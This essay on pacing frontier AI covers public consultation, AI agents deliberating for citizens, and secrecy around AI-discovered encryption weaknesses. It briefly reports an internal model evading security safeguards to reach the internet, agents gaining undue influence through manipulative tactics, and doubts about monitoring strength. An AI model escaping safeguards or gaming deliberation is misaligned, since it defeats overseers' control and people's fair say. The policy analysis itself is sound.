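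Supporters of pacing can reply that the public can't choose a direction if companies have already built everything before it decides. That makes pacing necessary for public control but not sufficient, because a company that spent an extra year only on tests and security might release a safer product that people still didn't want.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they got in its way. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively.

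Events in October supported Karpf's suspicion. Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Other critics think Amodei's plan would slow AI development too gradually. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he proposes that American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.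 Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's September plan within hours, but that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and the Trump administration then called it a hoax. On September 29, six companies, including Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. According to Basu, Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

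### How much time the companies have bought

Two developers have since slowed some of their work. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

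Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh, the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

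Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. All three estimates are medians from a model with a great deal of uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low.

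By these estimates, Anthropic's voluntary wait provides less time than any consultation in the table of processes needs. The proposed legal wait would provide just enough time for the Global Citizens' Assembly's seven weeks of meetings, if organisers had already recruited the members. Amodei's proposal would let a government agency extend the wait substantially, which would help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, but considers even Anthropic's highest safety standards badly inadequate. The five principles that Amodei now wants in law cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and capability thresholds, but none provides for public consultation. So the companies have begun to create time, but they have not said how the public might use it.

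### A fast draft and slower corrections

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a consultation in three tiers, so that the public would have said something useful whenever time ran out.

The fastest tier would use chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, so their developers could ask a huge number of people the same question in a week. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months, with separate results for each region where people disagree.

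In the middle tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. They could correct it and replace the models' reasons with their own. The slowest tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

Landemore recognises that the fast draft would have limited legitimacy, because people who use chatbots don't represent humanity and those who don't use them may have the most objections to them. She argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. But in many countries women waited more than a century for the vote, and there may not be that long to correct a decision about superintelligence.

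The models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using several models together might produce a record of where their answers differ, but a handful of companies would still control them all, and a developer is poorly placed to ask people whether it should slow down. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that companies don't own the process.

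### Preparing before the question arises

Recruiting members and teaching them the basics takes up much of an assembly's time. A standing assembly could do both in advance. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, who set the topics for temporary assemblies and follow up on their recommendations. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021.

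A standing assembly on AI could meet within days of a serious incident, and its members would already know what a training run is. But lobbyists would know whom to approach, and members might gradually come to think like the experts they met every month. Replacing a third of the members every six months would limit both problems, but more people would need training.

Limits that an assembly sets before an emergency can take effect as soon as one occurs. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, so nobody had to debate whether to stop when markets crashed in March 2020. An assembly could similarly recommend that a developer suspend training for 14 days whenever its agents break into another organisation's systems.

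Rules written in advance face the Collingridge dilemma again, because the people writing them have to guess what will go wrong. California's legislators defined a critical safety incident before any swarm of agents had attacked a company, and their definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Such rules therefore need a review date and someone with the power to act on unforeseen events.

### AI as mediator and as representative

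Software can also speed up the discussion itself. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement with the best overall predicted ranking, members criticise it, and the model revises it. In the main experiments, reported by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in 2024, British participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

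The Habermas Machine still needs people to write something for each new question. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a method that removes this requirement. An AI agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues on that person's behalf with other people's agents, while another agent drafts the policy. People could in principle contribute to hundreds of decisions this way, including technical ones they have no time to study.

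In the main test, 746 Americans each helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities three times: once by joining a discussion with four AI agents, once by sending an agent to speak for them, and once by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. The paper's headline figure, that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and speaking in person, comes from a longer questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed a little under 60 per cent of the gap. People thought sending an agent was about as fair as speaking themselves.

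These results do not show that an agent can replace a citizens' assembly. Even participants who spoke for themselves talked only to machines, so nobody in the study tried a discussion among humans. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with such a discussion, opinion split evenly. Satisfaction is also weak evidence that the budgets were good. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

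A separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions found ways to manipulate the system. Agents gained influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than any of four other models. Someone with a better model or a cleverer prompt could therefore have more say than others with the same right to take part. In the study with human participants, 80 per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

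The simulated discussions used invented people, whom a language model described using American demographic data. Such discussions are quick and cheap, and they could help organisers find confusing questions before real participants see them. But when Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, every group agreed at the earliest possible moment. Real people would almost certainly have argued for longer. The researchers say that their invented population is unlikely to match any real one. Invented people also cannot consent to a risk or hold a government to its promises.

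Faster discussion would also not shorten the slowest stage, which is the wait for an official response. Even if software had collected and sorted every opinion on copyright and AI in a week, the British process would have lasted about 13 months instead of 15. The French parliament passed the main climate law more than a year after the climate convention ended. To keep pace with AI development, a government would have to commit to a response date before opening a consultation.

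## What should be kept from the public

Even a well-timed consultation is of little use if participants can't see the evidence, but developers and governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold it. One of the main reasons is the risk that true information will do harm directly or help someone do harm, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard" in a 2011 paper.

Bostrom distinguished data hazards from idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because someone could build the virus from it. An idea hazard contains no instructions, but learning that something is possible can be enough to make a person attempt it. The same distinction applies to frontier AI. A description of how a model breaks into computers gives technical detail, while the news that a developer has such a model reveals only that it exists. A good reason for withholding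 the description may not justify withholding the news.

### Four reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Does it justify hiding technical detail? | Does it justify hiding the bare fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Often | Sometimes, until defenders have had a private warning |
| Help to rival states | Often | Sometimes |
| Trade secrets | Often | Rarely |
| Fear of public alarm | Rarely | Only if panic would itself do the damage |

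Instructions for breaking into a bank's software help a criminal far more than the news that someone has found a way in. The news still gives criminals a hint, but the bank can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about. A rival state can copy a published method, and even an announcement without the method may show it which research to fund and tempt it to cut corners to catch up. Trade secrets mostly concern methods, such as a cheaper way to train a model. A company may also want to keep a result quiet until launch, but that is a weak reason to leave people unaware of a risk to them.

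Fear of causing alarm is a reason to hide the existence of a danger, and banking provides the best example. In September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency funding, and customers queued the next day to withdraw their money. The withdrawals made the danger worse, because no bank can repay all its customers at once. A year later, the Bank of England secretly lent up to £61.6 billion to two other banks, RBS and HBOS, and told the public in November 2009. Public alarm about an AI model, by contrast, seldom makes the model more dangerous.

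Silence about a weakness also delays defenders. Suppose attackers would need 24 months to find it by themselves, or 18 months if they knew it existed, and defenders need 12 months to replace the system. If the discoverer warns everyone today, defenders finish six months before attackers find the weakness. If the discoverer stays silent for 14 months, defenders finish in month 26, at least two months too late. Silence makes sense if knowing that the weakness exists would let attackers find it in only 9 months. Even then, the discoverer could warn the most important defenders privately.

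### Cryptography research that Anthropic published

AI companies faced these questions in 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk.

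Anthropic was more careful with its next results, which concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new encryption standards designed to resist future quantum computers. It shared the results privately with several cryptographers in November, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). A new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, also examined them before Anthropic released four papers on November 30.

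One paper described a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of this kind of encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient but could not say whether it would ever become practical.

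The public therefore received the results and an independent assessment on the same day. But rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older system that much of the internet relies on. Knodel points out that the panel's launch fed the rumours, because people took it as evidence of a catastrophe. She still thinks that it was right to wait and that commentators should have waited too.

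### Findings that went only to the government

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a separate group of discoveries in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they and Google had been telling US officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, was among those told.

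On December 2, three federal bodies told the public, in a joint statement published by the NSA, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It did not specify which systems were affected or what the companies had found, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

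The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, said a day later that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards (NIST, 2026). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) observes that the quoted phrase appears to refer only to the published papers. If he is right, NIST's reassurance did not cover the findings people were most worried about.

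Outsiders soon worked out much of what officials had withheld. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software, compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and concluded the same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that some common elliptic curve systems were probably much weaker than experts had thought. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the New York Times reported on December 7 a major vulnerability in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. Officials could hardly have prevented this, because readers can infer what is weak from advice about what to replace. The method, which an attacker would need most, stayed secret.

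The warning was still worth giving. The NSA noted that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Even if a company replaces its encryption next year, the messages it sends this year will remain exposed, so each month without a warning adds to the messages that adversaries may be able to read.

### Whether to pause the research

The NSA reportedly wanted to limit the research as well as its publication. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work, limits on what customers can ask models to do, and a "first look" at significant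 findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed the reports on December 8 and denied that it was slowing AI.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause.

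The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries and have given no reason. The dates would help an attacker very little, although a rival might learn from them how long the work took. They would help the public judge whether the warning came quickly enough. If Anthropic knew of the weakness by October, as the New York Times reported, at least a month passed before the government told anyone else.

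Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepts secrecy about details but objects to slowing the research. She wants laboratories to disclose dangerous findings carefully, with time to assess them and protect the systems at risk (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). But people trust encryption because experts have tried to break it and failed, and she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. Her company sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the outcome. Still, the November papers support her argument, since three of the four gave people more reason to trust the new standards, and a pause would have prevented that too.

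The best argument for a pause is that an attack can't be stolen if it hasn't been developed. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work. A pause reduces that danger but does not stop someone else from making the same discovery. OpenAI reportedly reproduced Anthropic's finding within about two months. Governments could once keep mathematics secret for longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, invented the method now called RSA in 1973, four years before three researchers at MIT published it.

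One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a long pause could let Chinese attackers learn about weaknesses before American defenders do. A narrower limit would let researchers establish that a system is weak but stop them from building a working attack. That line is hard to draw in mathematics, where proving that an attack exists can be most of the work of building it.

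### Telling the people who can fix it

Software researchers handle such problems through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, sets a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes. Without a deadline, they could ignore the report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install it.

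In 2025, Project Zero began announcing that a product had a flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. It named the product and said when the deadline would expire, but still withheld the technical details. The public could therefore learn that a flaw existed and see whether the maker was taking too long to fix it.

The routine can work even when a flaw affects software from many companies. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious weakness in the system that directs internet traffic. He told the main software makers in secret, and they released fixes together that July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but one of them guessed it in 13 days. By then, many users had installed the fix.

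| Step | Flaw in one program | Weakness in common encryption | AI model that could help make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell those who can fix it | The maker | Standards bodies and thousands of companies | The developer, DNA suppliers and health agencies |
| Wait for a fix | Weeks or months | Often years | No complete fix |
| Publish | Full details | The fact early, details after most users have switched | The fact, but perhaps never all the details |

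The elliptic curve weakness partly fits the routine, because replacements for the old encryption already exist and some companies that can install them had advance notice. According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing. But neither the companies nor the government has announced a date for publishing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, which would be a natural time to review what they could release.

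Disclosure deadlines are a worse fit for dangerous abilities in AI models. The developer that discovers the ability also owns the model, so no outsider holds it to a deadline. Better safeguards on one model also don't help if a rival's model gains the same ability a few months later. A deadline could still apply to disclosing that the ability exists. A developer could give defenders 60 days' private notice and then have to tell the public, whether or not everyone was ready. It could still withhold details that would always be useful to an attacker.

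### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier described his result at a conference that September, so the dispute was about whether to publish the details.

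The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. In December, the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the information needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to share the omitted information with scientists and health officials who needed it. The next month, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

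Nobody found a practical and legal way to share the missing parts with the right people. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. The board examined revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The new versions explained more clearly the benefits of the work, such as helping scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also clarified that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

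One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce this result, and that the experts who spoke had a stake in similar research. The public could weigh his complaint because it knew who sat on the board, how they had voted and the reasons they gave. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, though this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

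The comparison with AI is limited because a reader of the flu papers still needed a laboratory and years of training to make the virus, whereas anyone who gets access to a model with a dangerous ability can use that ability. This difference strengthens the case for protecting the model itself, but not for hiding its existence.

### Who decides what stays secret

People who keep information secret often have a stake in what it would show. A developer wants its safeguards to look adequate, and a code-breaking agency may want to use a weakness it ought to report. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017, criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Many victims had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two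 months earlier. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that AI found in 2026, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can look for them. In October 2026, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the cryptography case, Soghoian understands that the experts who know the findings have promised not to discuss them and would lose access if they did. If officials were wrong to say there was no immediate threat, the experts best placed to correct them could not do so publicly. Soghoian also fears that companies without solid information will break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption.

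Finally, secrecy can give a few officials power that nobody else can check. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. But outsiders can't tell whether officials treated all companies equally or let through a model they should have stopped. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work under the proposed rules.

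Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption is a "huge national security issue" and that officials are right to decide "who sees what when". An elected government has a better claim than a company to make that choice, and congressional committees can hear secret evidence. But voters can't hold officials responsible for decisions they have never heard of. The government could publish which agency reviews models, under what legal power, and how many models it has held back, without revealing how to break a code.

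### Between silence and full publication

Removing sensitive passages works well when the conclusion makes sense without them. A developer can publish a model's score on a biology test and withhold the questions. A safety case is harder to redact, because the sensitive evidence may be what supports the conclusion. Under California's law, the developer also chooses what to cut. As the bird flu dispute showed, somebody must then get the missing parts to the people who need them.

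Delaying publication makes sense when defenders can use the time to remove the danger, provided that someone sets a date for publication or review. Without a date, the people who benefit from secrecy can always ask for more time.

A developer can also disclose that a model has a dangerous ability while restricting access to that ability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Legislators could then debate the threshold even though they could not test the abilities. They still had to rely on OpenAI's account of the result, so a summary by outsiders, such as the cryptographers' review of the November papers, is more convincing.

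Reviewers with security clearances can examine evidence that a redacted report would have to leave out. The US government tried this in 1993 for its Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher but gave the authorities a way to listen. Five outside experts studied the cipher and found it sound. They were probably right, because researchers found no practical way to break it after the government published it in 1998. But their report did not cover the part of the chip that gave the authorities access. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around that part.

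Cleared reviewers can also leak what they learn, even unintentionally, and the AI Futures Project's rough estimates suggest that this risk is large. A small group of reviewers limits the risk but is more likely to miss something. Its members should be able to choose their own questions and tell the public when a developer or the NSA refuses to answer one.
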